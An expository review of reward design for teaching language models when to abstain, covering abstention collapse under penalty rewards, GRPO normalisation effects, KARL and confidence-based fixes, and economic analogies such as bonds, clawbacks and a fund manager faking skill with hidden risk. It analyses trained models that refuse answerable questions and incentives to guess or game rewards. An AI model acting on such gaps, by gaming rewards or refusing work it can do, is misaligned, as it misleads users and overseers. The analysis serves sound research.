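Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure. Four fifths of the training questions are hard, and the model gets 25% of them right. The rest are easy, and it gets 95% right. On average, the model scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 4.5 = −3.125 points when it answers a hard question and 0.95 − 0.05 × 4.5 = 0.725 points when it answers an easy one.

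| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.355 |
| Answer nothing | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

A model that starts by answering every question can gain 2.355 points by answering none, and only another 0.145 by learning which ones to answer. Its score therefore improves fastest if it becomes less inclined to answer questions in general.

Developers usually expect an anchor, the penalty for drifting away from the original model, to prevent such extremes. Che and colleagues show that it fails here because it weakens at the same rate as the reward signal. Training adjusts an internal score for answering, and the probability of answering, a, rises with that score along an S-shaped curve. The slope of the curve is a(1 − a), and it multiplies both forces on the score:

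- The push from the reward is a(1 − a) times the average reward for an answer.
- The pull from the anchor is a(1 − a) times the anchor's strength times the distance the score has moved.

The slope is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The distance in the second formula grows as the model answers less often, but much too slowly to make up for the shrinking slope. Once the model has almost stopped answering, it gets hardly any signal that answering easy questions would earn points, and hardly any pull back towards its old behaviour.

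The anchor also does little to discourage total silence. If the original model answered 88% of questions, complete silence counts as a drift of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, on the standard measure. At a typical anchor strength of 0.01, this subtracts 0.02 points per question, compared with the 2.355 points that silence gains. Measuring the drift in the opposite direction would make the deduction for total silence infinite, but standard training doesn't do that.

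In Che and colleagues' analysis, the collapse requires three conditions. Answering everything must lose points on average. The questions must share a decision mechanism, so that losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. Abstaining must be a separate action the model can take instead of answering. If the model learned whether to answer each question independently, it would abstain on the hard ones and keep answering the easy ones, apart from a few close to the threshold.

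The average reward rises throughout, because a model that answers fewer questions incurs fewer penalties. In the analysis, doubling the training time roughly halves the remaining loss. A developer who watches only the reward sees it climb steeply and level off near zero, much as it would in a successful run. The developer would also need to track how often the model answers questions it is known to get right.

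### Tests on two models

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, with a penalty of 4.5 and factual questions in about the proportions above. They made the model begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read off the exact probability that it would answer.

On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. All three runs gave the same result. The model could still answer correctly, and was right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

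They then repeated each run with the anchor but without the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 100%. This is good evidence that losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. At the end of the original runs, the measured reward signal was zero and the anchor's pull was almost zero.

A single run with the 7B version showed that a model can start answering again. This model was more cautious at the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to refuse. It too had almost stopped answering by step ten, and its answer rate stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, so a run that ended in that period would have missed the recovery. The model recovered before step 8,000, although on average it still answered only 65% of the easy questions.

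The researchers made a collapse likely by choosing a mixture of questions on which answering everything loses heavily. Both models are from the same family, and neither could refuse in its own words. The school mathematics runs in *Honesty Is a Race* partly address that last limitation, because the model in those runs wrote out "I don't know". At a penalty of about 9, it abstained even on problems it had always solved before training. When the penalty was low enough for the model to keep answering, it also answered most of the problems where its success rate had been below the threshold. In both cases, its behaviour on one problem depended heavily on how it did on the others.

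### A penalty of 4.5 that acts like a penalty of 1

The collapse doesn't depend on GRPO, since the full-model runs used a related method that only compares each reward with the average of the others. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can remove the effect of the penalty's size.

In a group of eight responses, one might answer while the other seven abstain. If the answer is wrong, the rewards are −4.5 and seven zeros, with an average of −0.5625 and a standard deviation of about 1.49. The wrong answer's advantage is (−4.5 + 0.5625)/1.49, or about −2.65. If the answer is correct, the average is 0.125, the standard deviation is about 0.33, and the advantage is about +2.65.

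| The only answer in the group | Reward | Advantage, average subtracted | Advantage, also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | +0.875 | +2.65 |
| Wrong | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |
| Confidence at which the two balance | | 82% | 50% |

A larger penalty increases the standard deviation by the same factor, so the increase cancels out and every penalty has the same effect as a penalty of 1. On a question that the model gets right 70% of the time, an answer loses 0.65 points on average, but training on these groups still pushes the model towards answering.

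Groups with a single answer matter most once the model answers less than about once per group. When answers are more common, the balance point stays at 82%. On questions the model gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, training therefore raises a low answer rate and lowers a high one, until the rate settles at a level that depends on the group size instead of the penalty. In a group of two responses, the size of the penalty never matters, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

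Che and colleagues confirmed the cancellation with a simple decision rule that had four adjustable numbers. The rule used a signal from the 1.5B model and answers graded in advance. When answers were rare, the training signal had the same direction and strength whether the penalty was 1, 4 or 9. They didn't test this on a full model.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes another variant of GRPO, called DAPO, which discards groups in which all the rewards are equal and samples new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the reward signal per sampled response unchanged. A silent model, whose groups consist almost entirely of abstentions, therefore gets no more signal from each response. With DAPO, a model falls silent in fewer training steps but needs just as many responses.

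### Keeping the size of the penalty

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) provides full-scale evidence for the cancellation. It aimed to train a single model that follows whatever confidence threshold the user states in the prompt. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* had tried this by matching the penalty for each question to a randomly chosen threshold, but the trained model made about the same number of errors at every threshold.

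He and colleagues trace this failure to the standard deviation. The size of the penalty cancels out in every group with only two different rewards, and groups whose rewards are all the same provide no training signal. The size matters only in groups that contain a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Such groups were rare at the start of training and became rarer. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 didn't solve the problem.

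Subtracting the average without dividing restores the size of the penalty, but a few questions with high thresholds can then outweigh all the others, because the penalty is 9 at a threshold of 90% and 99 at a threshold of 99%. He and colleagues therefore gradually shrink all three rewards at high thresholds during training. At a 90% threshold, the rewards start at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −9 for an error, and end at 0.1, 0 and −0.9. The break-even confidence stays at 90% throughout.

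They trained Qwen3-4B this way and tested it on eight sets of questions. As the stated threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model again behaved almost identically at every threshold during training. It also failed to respond differently to different thresholds when they used the fully shrunken rewards from the start, so removing the division wasn't enough by itself.

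The method kept most of the model's ability. With a threshold of zero, the model got 57.4% of all the questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with a binary reward. The method still failed on obscure facts. On the SimpleQA questions that it chose to answer, even a 30B model's accuracy was an average of 37 percentage points below the stated threshold.

These models could abstain, but they didn't learn to always abstain. One likely reason is that a tenth of the training questions had a threshold of zero, where abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer. Many others had low thresholds, at which answering usually gained points.

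### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' own fix removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence. When people use the model, a separate program withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. The answer rate during training is always 100%, so training can't drive it to zero, and every answer gives new evidence of how often the model is right.

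The reward is a Brier score plus a reward for correctness, close to that of Damani and colleagues. Che and colleagues argue that the correctness reward should be worth more than 1 point, and they use 2. With 1 point, an honest model's expected reward is p², leaving out a constant, so raising its chance of success on a very hard question from 0% to 1% adds only 0.0001. With 2 points, the expected reward is p + p², and the same improvement adds about 0.01, which gives the model a much stronger incentive to improve on very hard questions.

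They trained the same two models with this reward on the same mixture of questions. The 1.5B model's confidence cleared the 82% threshold on about 80% of easy questions, up from 47%, and the 7B model's cleared it on 98%. Accuracy and calibration also improved. The larger model could therefore show nearly all the answers that the penalty had suppressed for most of its earlier run.

A small added component estimated this confidence from the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that a written confidence would work as well. Damani and colleagues trained models to write their confidence, and He and colleagues compared that method with their own by withholding answers whose confidence fell below each threshold. Averaged over thresholds and questions, written confidence scored higher with the 4B model (0.235 against 0.214) and lower with the 30B model (0.236 against 0.261).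 The model that wrote its confidence used only multiples of 10%, so a threshold of 85% would withhold the same answers as one of 90%.

### KARL and the abstention trap

Another way to avoid silence is to keep abstention in training but change when it earns a reward, as Cheng Gao, Cheng Huang and colleagues did in *KARL*. They trained two open models on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions and compared their method with the usual binary and ternary rewards.

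| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Binary | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0.0% |
| | Ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | Binary | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| | Ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

The binary reward made both models far more accurate, while the ternary reward left them less accurate than before training. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop to an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and these outnumber the other groups from which a model can learn whether to abstain. Each group of wrong answers and abstentions makes abstaining more likely, before the model has had much chance to find out which questions it can learn to answer. Reducing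 the reward for abstaining wouldn't weaken this push as long as abstaining still earned more than an error, because these groups contain only two different rewards and the division cancels the gap between them.

With the smallest batch size tested, Llama soon abstained on every question. All the rewards were then equal, and learning stopped. The runs in the table were less extreme, and they succeeded by the reward used to train them. At a penalty of 1, Llama's average score under the ternary reward rose from −0.17 to 0.23. But the models also gave up many correct answers.

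KARL's reward for abstaining depends on the other responses in the group:

- If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn 1, while errors and abstentions both earn −1.
- If no response is correct, abstentions earn 1 and errors earn −1.

Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use KARL's reward and half use the binary reward, which gives no signal when a group contains only errors and abstentions. In the second, every question uses KARL's reward, which turns many of the remaining errors into abstentions.

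Both halves of the first stage matter. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. When they used only KARL's reward from the start, Llama got 36.0% of the questions right instead of 42.7%. Without the second stage, it got 50.6% right but 31.4% wrong. A developer has to let the model guess long enough to learn which questions it can answer, without letting it stop abstaining.

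Whether KARL is better than the ternary reward depends on how much harm an error does. Per 100 questions, Llama trained with KARL gave 7.8 more correct answers and 5.2 more wrong ones than Llama trained with the ternary reward, so it scores higher at any penalty below 1.5. Qwen trained with KARL gave 14.4 more correct answers and 19.1 more wrong ones, so it scores higher only at penalties below about 0.75. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because, in their reliability score, the relative weight of errors and correct answers depends on how often a model abstains.

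The improvement carried over best to BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Llama's accuracy there was 57.7% with KARL and 39.0% with the ternary reward, and KARL cut its errors from 43.9% before training to 9.5%. The KARL and ternary models would tie only at a penalty of 3.4.

KARL also makes the threshold depend on the size of the group. Suppose seven of eight responses answer a question, each with probability p of being correct, and the eighth can answer or abstain. Abstaining earns 1 only if the other seven are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while answering earns 1 with probability p. The two probabilities are equal when p is about 20%, which is the threshold for answering. With 64 responses, the same calculation gives about 5%. The threshold rises as more responses abstain, but it never depends on how much an error would harm the user.

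### Why ternary rewards worked elsewhere

Wei and colleagues used the same ternary reward and found far less overcaution. Che and colleagues see no contradiction. The penalty was 1, so cancelling its size had no effect, and the training data may not have met the first condition for collapse.

The published results fit the second explanation. With retrieved documents, Wei and colleagues' Llama model was right slightly more often than wrong even before training, so its answers gained more points than they lost. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, both models started with more wrong answers than right ones. Qwen, whose answers lost the most points, also ended up abstaining the most. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer can easily check the balance of right and wrong answers before training.

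The training set-up matters as well as the reward. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG and then tested it on Natural Questions without documents, where it got 43.8% right and 30.9% wrong. Gao and colleagues started from the same model and used the same reward, but trained on Natural Questions. Their model got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong. It declined to answer much more often, even though it had been trained on the same kind of questions.

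Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also trained Llama with a ternary reward without a collapse. They then added an adjustment that makes abstaining more attractive when most answers in the group are wrong and less attractive when most are right. The adjusted version beat the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, barely more than half. Each result comes from a single run, and training lasted only 20 steps, so the results reveal little about longer runs.

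*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that search for information before answering. Its reward for abstaining falls as the model's estimated chance of success rises. A second adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains too often across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains too rarely. This directly counteracts a drift towards always abstaining. But the basic rule, like the adjustment in *TIAR*, favours answering whenever the estimated chance of success is above 50%. Neither would give the 82% threshold that a penalty of 4.5 is meant to set.

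## Bonds posted in advance

A developer can deduct 4.5 points from a model even though the model owns nothing. A principal who deals with people has to worry about whether they can pay a penalty, so she sometimes asks for the money first, as with bail. *The Bail System* explains that an American court typically sets a bond as security for a defendant's appearance at trial, and a defendant who stays away forfeits what he pledged.

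### Giving the agent something to lose

In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) applied the idea to police officers, auditors and other officials who might take bribes. Becker and Stigler considered both rewarding enforcers and making them post bonds, according to Polinsky and Shavell (2001).

Paying officials more and requiring a bond are closely related methods. Suppose an official can take a $1,000 bribe, with a 10% chance of being caught. If he is caught, he loses the bribe and his job, and has to live on what he could earn elsewhere. Before counting the lost job, the bribe gains him $900 on average, so the job must pay at least $9,000 more than the alternative to keep him honest. The government can recover this expense by charging him $9,000 to join. The fee then works as a bond, because he earns it back through his wages unless he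 is caught taking a bribe.

Akerlof and Katz (1989), in *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles*, asked whether withheld wages could replace such a fee. If a worker gains $50 from a day of shirking and his employer has a 1% chance of noticing, he must stand to lose at least $5,000 to be deterred. A worker who posts that sum on his first day never has a reason to shirk, but one who builds it up from withheld wages has almost nothing to lose at first, so he shirks until the fund is large enough.

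In theory, a firm that required large enough bonds from its workers could spend almost nothing on monitoring them. But in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989) found that American firms used a great deal of monitoring and hardly any bonds. Workers' lack of cash only partly explains this, since most could post something. Workers may also fear that an employer will accuse them falsely and keep the money. Sending forfeited bonds to charity wouldn't remove this danger, because the employer could still threaten a false accusation to demand longer hours or lower pay. Dickens and colleagues think the most likely obstacles are legal limits on penalty clauses and the damage that harsh punishments do to morale.

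A bond also can't exceed what the agent owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. A $2,000 precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident by five percentage points would prevent $5,000 of harm on average but save him only $1,500, so he won't take it. In Shavell's model, an injurer who must pay for every accident takes no care at all if his assets are low enough.

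### An endowment of points

A language model has no assets, but a developer can give it points to lose. Suppose it starts with 3 points and faces one question. A correct answer adds 1 point, for a total of 4. An error takes away 3, leaving 0, and abstaining leaves the balance at 3. The confidence threshold for answering is 75%, the same as with a penalty of 3 and no starting points, because the model gets the starting points whatever it does.

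If the balance can't fall below zero over a series of questions, one early error can use up the whole stake. Suppose that has happened, one question remains, and the model is 20% sure of its answer. A correct guess gains a point and a wrong one loses nothing, so guessing is worth 0.2 points on average. If the balance could go negative, the 3-point penalty for a wrong answer would make the guess worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points. The scoring rule still lists that penalty, but the model can't lose any more points, so it now faces a binary reward.

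| Balance before the last question | Points an error would cost | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 67% |
| 3 or more | 3 | 75% |

The owners of a failing bank have already lost their own money, and depositors or a public insurer will bear any further losses. The owners may therefore favour risky loans that could save the bank. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

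Real banks often behave more cautiously than this. *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2019) found that distressed banks reduced their risk in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They slowed their lending, issued shares and cut dividends. Bankers may have careers and licences to protect, while a model rewarded only for its final balance has neither.

A stake deters guessing less if the model can guess without penalty after losing it. Suppose a model with 3 points faces one question now and ten more on which it will be 20% sure. If it gets the first one wrong, it loses all 3 points and can then guess at the others until it gets one right and stop, which gives it an 89% chance of finishing with a point. An error on the first question therefore lowers its expected final score by about 2.1 points instead of 3, and the confidence it needs to justify answering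 falls from 75% to 68%.

If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, those later guesses gain the model 0.89 points on average and leave its users about 9.8 points worse off.

A model can gamble selectively only if it has some information about its balance. If nobody tells it which earlier answers were wrong, it has to treat all guesses alike, whether or not a wrong one would lose points. If the balance is empty half the time and at least 3 points otherwise, an error on the last question loses 1.5 points on average, so the confidence threshold for answering is 60% whether or not the balance is empty.

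Long tasks can have the same flaw even when they don't mention a stake. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks something it should have left alone scores zero, and further damage can't lower its score.

### Larger stakes and fresh starts

A larger stake delays the problem. Each error takes three points, so a stake of 30 covers ten errors, and a stake of 300 ensures that the floor never matters in a series of 100 questions. The developer can grant that many points, but removing the floor has the same effect and makes the stake unnecessary.

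Starting a model with no points is the worst choice. A model that must earn its stake from correct answers has nothing to lose at first, like Akerlof and Katz's new worker, so we should expect it to guess freely until it has built up some points.

The developer can also give the model a fresh 3 points for every question. This works if the total reward is the sum of the results of all the questions, because earlier losses still count. But if the developer tops the balance back up to 3 whenever it falls below that, and rewards only the final balance, a model with 3 points loses nothing by guessing. A model with 4 points loses only 1 point if it gets the last question wrong, so the threshold for answering it is 50%.

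Another possibility is to end the series when the balance reaches zero. This prevents the model from guessing without penalty afterwards, but it can make the model too cautious. If a model with 3 points still has ten questions ahead that it is certain to get right, an error now would lose it 13 points: the 3 it has and the 10 it would have earned. It should answer the current question only if it is more than 93% sure, even though the harm to the user justifies a threshold of only 75%.

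### Letting the model choose its stake

A stake that the model chooses for itself is a wager, and its size can reveal how confident the model is. An even bet, in which the model gains or loses whatever it stakes, reveals very little. The model should bet the maximum when it is more than 50% sure and nothing otherwise, so it bets the same amount at 60% confidence as at 99%.

Larger bets have to come with worse odds. For example, the model could pick a number s between 0 and 1, gain 2s − s² if it is correct and lose s² if it is wrong. It then does best to pick the number that matches its confidence. This is Damani and colleagues' reward for stated confidence, presented as a bet.

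| Number chosen | Gain if correct | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Moving from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.15 to the gain and 0.45 to the loss, so it is worthwhile only for a model that is more than 75% sure.

The model's balance limits how much confidence its wager can show. With 0.36 points left, it can't choose an option above 0.6, so a user can't tell whether it is 60% or 99% sure. If the developer instead lets it bet points it doesn't have and forgives the debt, a model with no points left should claim certainty every time.

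### Bonds from people who have money

The developer has money to lose, and so does the operator, the company that offers the model to users as part of a product. Either can give a warranty, which is a promise to compensate users for wrong answers. It can also set money aside as collateral, so that users know it will be able to pay, or buy insurance.

Firms with few assets have little reason to insure voluntarily. In Shavell's example, an owner with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of his premium on harm he would never have had to pay for. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for car owners. The firm then pays for the expected harm through its premium, which discourages activities that do more harm than good.

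Compulsory insurance can also make firms careless. In Shavell's model, a fully insured firm takes no precautions unless the insurer can observe them and adjust the premium to match, in which case the firm takes the right amount of care. An insurer of language models would therefore need to test how often each model gives wrong answers and charge more for a model that guesses confidently. Under a flat premium, a fully insured operator would save nothing on claims by switching to a more careful model.

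A government could require a minimum level of assets instead, but this would keep out some firms that could afford the expected harm. Shavell imagines a chemical plant with expected losses of about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay the $100,000.

He also considers extending liability to someone with more money, as when employers are liable for harm their employees cause. This reduces risk to the extent that the other party has assets at stake and can control what the injurer does. A large developer is a good candidate because it has substantial assets and sets the model's training reward.

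### Paying model providers for results

A customer can put a provider's income at risk without asking for a deposit. In *Delegated Classification*, Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld (2023) studied a client who hires another firm to train a machine learning system. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, the contract that gets good work for the smallest budget has a simple threshold form.

*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) is about companies that sell text from language models. These companies usually charge a fixed rate per token, so they can increase their profit by secretly using a cheaper model. A contract that pays according to quality can prevent this. Suppose the better model costs the provider $1 more per programming task and passes the tests 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the cheaper one. A payment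 of $5 for each pass is then just enough to make the better model worth using. If the cheaper model passed 50% of the time instead, the payment would have to be $10.

Saig and colleagues found this effect in published results for three sizes of Code Llama, an open programming model. The easier of two problem sets required higher payments because the models' pass rates on it were closer together. When the customer didn't know the provider's exact costs, the payments rose by about 15%.

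These contracts all have limited liability. For programming tasks, the best contract pays something for a pass and nothing for a failure. This gets the provider to use the better model, but the provider earns nothing when that model reports that it can't solve a problem. The provider therefore has an incentive to have the model guess.

For conversations, which another language model had scored from 1 to 10, some of the best contracts paid nothing for the lowest scores, a basic rate for the middle ones and extra for the highest. This could work like a ternary reward if the grader gave "I don't know" a middle score and wrong answers the lowest scores. The basic rate would also have to be high enough to match the harm an error does. Saig and colleagues calculated all these contracts from benchmark data and didn't try them on a real provider.

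### Collateral for AI agents

AI agents have begun to buy and sell services, which makes the question of collateral more practical. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes how the necessary infrastructure has developed. The payment system x402, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for data and computing power with digital currency. ERC-8004, a standard proposed for the Ethereum blockchain in August 2025, provides registers of agents' identities and reputations. ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a client's payment in escrow until an evaluator releases it or orders a refund.

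The money in this escrow belongs to the client. An agent that delivers bad work earns no fee, so unless it has something else to lose, it ends up no worse off than if it had turned the job down.

A good reputation can serve as a bond, because an agent that loses it loses future work. But an agent may be able to abandon a ruined identity and start again under a new one. If an agent could steal $1,000 from its clients, and a new identity and the lost business would cost it $700, it would gain $300 by cheating, and a stake of more than $300 would deter it. Gatta and colleagues point out that reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because clients entrust more money to an agent with a good record. Stakes can also make honest work more expensive, and so affect how much effort an agent puts in.

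Several papers propose stakes of this kind:

- *AgentCity* (2026) would take an agent's full stake if its fault ended a mission. The minimum stake depends on the chance of detection. The paper estimates that human reviewers would notice an agent wasting resources 20% to 40% of the time, while some automatic checks would almost never notice. At 20%, the stake must be about five times what the agent gains, and at zero no stake is large enough.
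- *TRUST* (2025) would make human auditors of models' reasoning post stakes. An auditor who votes wrongly might lose money, with a higher probability if his past record is poor.
- *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents deposit computing time, which they would forfeit for breaking a contract. It leaves the detailed design to future work.

In all of these schemes, someone has to supply the stake. An agent could build one up from its earnings, but a new agent would need its operator to post the money.

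### From an operator's losses to the training reward

Taking money from an operator doesn't change a model. The loss has to lead someone to change the model's training or the software around it, for instance in these steps:

1. A user claims compensation for a wrong answer, and the operator records the question, the answer and the amount.
2. The operator compares the cost of errors with the value of correct answers. If each error costs it $30 and each correct answer earns it $10, it should want answers only at 75% confidence or more.
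3. The operator withholds less certain answers, or asks the developer for a model that abstains more often.
4. The developer sets an error penalty of 3 and trains the model on questions like those that led to claims.

The cost of an error can fail to pass from the user to the operator, or from the operator to the developer. If only one in four harmed users makes a claim, an error costs the operator $7.50 on average, and the operator's preferred threshold drops to 43%. When the developer is a separate company, it may notice the losses only if the operator demands a lower price or switches to another model.

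As a shortcut, an operator could describe the bond in the prompt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested how well models follow payoffs described in a prompt. Each model could keep a sure reward, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a danger facing another agent. Its share of the team's reward determined which choice earned it more. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above.

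Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where paying lost it points, although it could always tell which choice earned more. This is consistent with it prioritising the other agent's safety, which may be welcome, but it means an operator can't assume that telling a model what it stands to gain or lose will change what it does.

Claims can also arrive years after the mistake. An error in a contract that a model drafted may cost nobody anything until long after the developer has finished training that model.

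## Clawbacks: taking reward back when an error comes to light

With a clawback, the principal pays first and recovers the money if the work later proves bad. This suits errors that take years to surface. Many banks use a milder version, the deferred bonus, which they hold back for a few years and reduce or cancel if results turn bad.

### Deferred bonuses and Rule 10D-1

*The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector* (Noe and Young, 2012) describes several forms of deferred bonus. A bank can wait to pay until it has seen three to five years of returns. It can pay in shares that the employee doesn't fully own until those years have passed, so the bonus shrinks if the bank does badly. Some investment banks have proposed paying in bonds that turn into shares if the bank gets into serious trouble. Noe and Young doubt that these bonds discourage risk, because a riskier bank has to pay more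 interest on them, which makes up for the greater chance of loss.

American law requires clawbacks at companies listed on a stock exchange. Congress ordered this in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, adopted the details in 2022 as Rule 10D-1. If a company has to correct its published accounts because of a material error, it must recover any bonuses that its executives received in the previous three financial years because of the wrong figures. The rule covers current and former executives, even those who had nothing to do with the error. An older law covers only the chief executive and the chief financial officer, and it applies only after misconduct.

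The company recovers only the excess. An executive who received a bonus of $1 million but would have received $400,000 under the correct accounts has to return $600,000. If the error had only a 30% chance of coming to light, the false figures were still worth $420,000 to her on average. The rule reduces the expected gain from misreporting but doesn't make it negative.

The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022) presents the rule mainly as a matter of fairness to shareholders. The SEC also predicted, before the rule took effect, that it would discourage misreporting. But a clawback can tempt managers to play down an error to avoid a recovery. According to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules on Compensation Clawbacks*, SEC staff suggested that covering minor corrections to the accounts as well as major ones would reduce this temptation.

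Hedge funds give some idea of what happens without clawbacks, which Foster and Young described in 2008 as fairly unusual in the industry. Ben-David and colleagues estimate that investors kept only 36 cents of every dollar their money earned above a risk-free return. The researchers attribute this partly to performance fees that investors never got back and partly to investors' habit of chasing high returns.

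### Why returning the reward isn't enough

The executive's arithmetic also applies to a training reward, although neither the SEC nor Noe and Young make the connection. Suppose a grader accepts a wrong answer and gives it 1 point. With probability q, the error later comes to light and the developer takes the point back. Even an answer that was certain to be wrong then earns 1 − q points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If 80% of errors come to light, the wrong answer earns 0.2 points on average. If all of them do, it earns 0, the same as abstaining, so any chance of being right still makes a guess worthwhile.

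The developer therefore has to take back more than the original reward. If it recovers m points for each error that comes to light, an answer with probability p of being correct earns on average

p + (1 − p)(1 − qm).

This equals zero at the desired threshold t when

qm − 1 = t/(1 − t), or m = 1/(q(1 − t)).

For a threshold of 75% and an 80% chance of discovery, m is 5, which is the original point plus a penalty of 4. An immediate grader that catches 80% of errors needs the same penalty, so the delay itself doesn't change the calculation.

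| Share of errors that come to light | Points to recover for a 50% threshold | For a 75% threshold | For a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 50 |

Refunds have the same weakness. Suppose a company charges $5 for an AI review of a contract and returns the $5 if a mistake turns up. Ignoring its costs and reputation, the company never does worse by selling a careless review than by turning the customer away.

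An employer can rarely recover five times a bonus, because the employee may not have the money. A partial solution is to hold back several years' bonuses and cancel all of them after one bad result. An employee with four earlier bonuses still at risk would then lose those and the current one, five in total, for a single error. But a new employee has no earlier bonuses to lose, so m is only 1.

### How an unskilled manager imitates a skilled one

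Clawbacks work even less well if the agent can choose how often his failures show. Foster and Young illustrate this with an imaginary fund manager called Oz, who raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds by 10% a year. He charges 2% of the fund each year, plus 20% of any return above that of the bonds. Oz has no skill as an investor, so he does this instead:

1. He sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The fair price of each option is $100,000.
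2. He sells 111 of them and puts the proceeds, along with the original $100 million, into government bonds that yield 4%.
3. Nine times out of ten, the event doesn't happen and he owes the buyers nothing. The fund is then worth about $115.5 million, so it seems to have beaten the bonds easily.
4. One time in ten, he has to pay out $111 million, which leaves the investors with about $4.5 million.

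The gamble is fair, because the options sell for exactly what they cost the fund on average. It adds nothing to the investors' average return, and they also pay Oz's fees. Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a collapse, and he can expect to earn more than $19 million in that time.

The same method can imitate any record. To multiply the fund by x relative to the benchmark, the manager arranges a gamble that succeeds with probability 1/x and otherwise wipes out the fund. The expected multiple is x × 1/x = 1, so this gamble is fair too. Imitating someone who beats the benchmark by 3% a year means risking ruin with a probability of about 2.9% each year. The table shows the chance that the imitator's record survives for a given time.

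| Excess return imitated each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

This is why an unskilled manager can game any fee that carries no penalties. Suppose a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years and earns total fees of M. An unskilled imitator has a 74% chance of producing the same returns and earning M. If his fund collapses, his fee can't fall below zero, so he expects at least 0.74M. The skilled manager's fund also grows to about 1.34 times the benchmark, while the imitator's only matches it on average. Relative to the value of the fund, the skilled manager's fees are M/1.34, or 0.74M, which is no more than the imitator's. This holds for any formula that bases the fee on returns, because the imitator copies those returns.

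More frequent reports don't help either. A manager who has to report every day can split the annual risk into 365 smaller ones and have the same chance of an unbroken record. Skilled managers can also add such gambles to their real returns, so skill doesn't rule out a hidden risk.

### Why delay and penalties don't separate them

Noe and Young show that deferring a bonus changes little. In their example, a trader manages $500 million and seems to beat the stock market by 5% a year by taking a 5% annual risk of losing everything. His bonus is 20% of the gain over the market, or about 1% of the fund each year.

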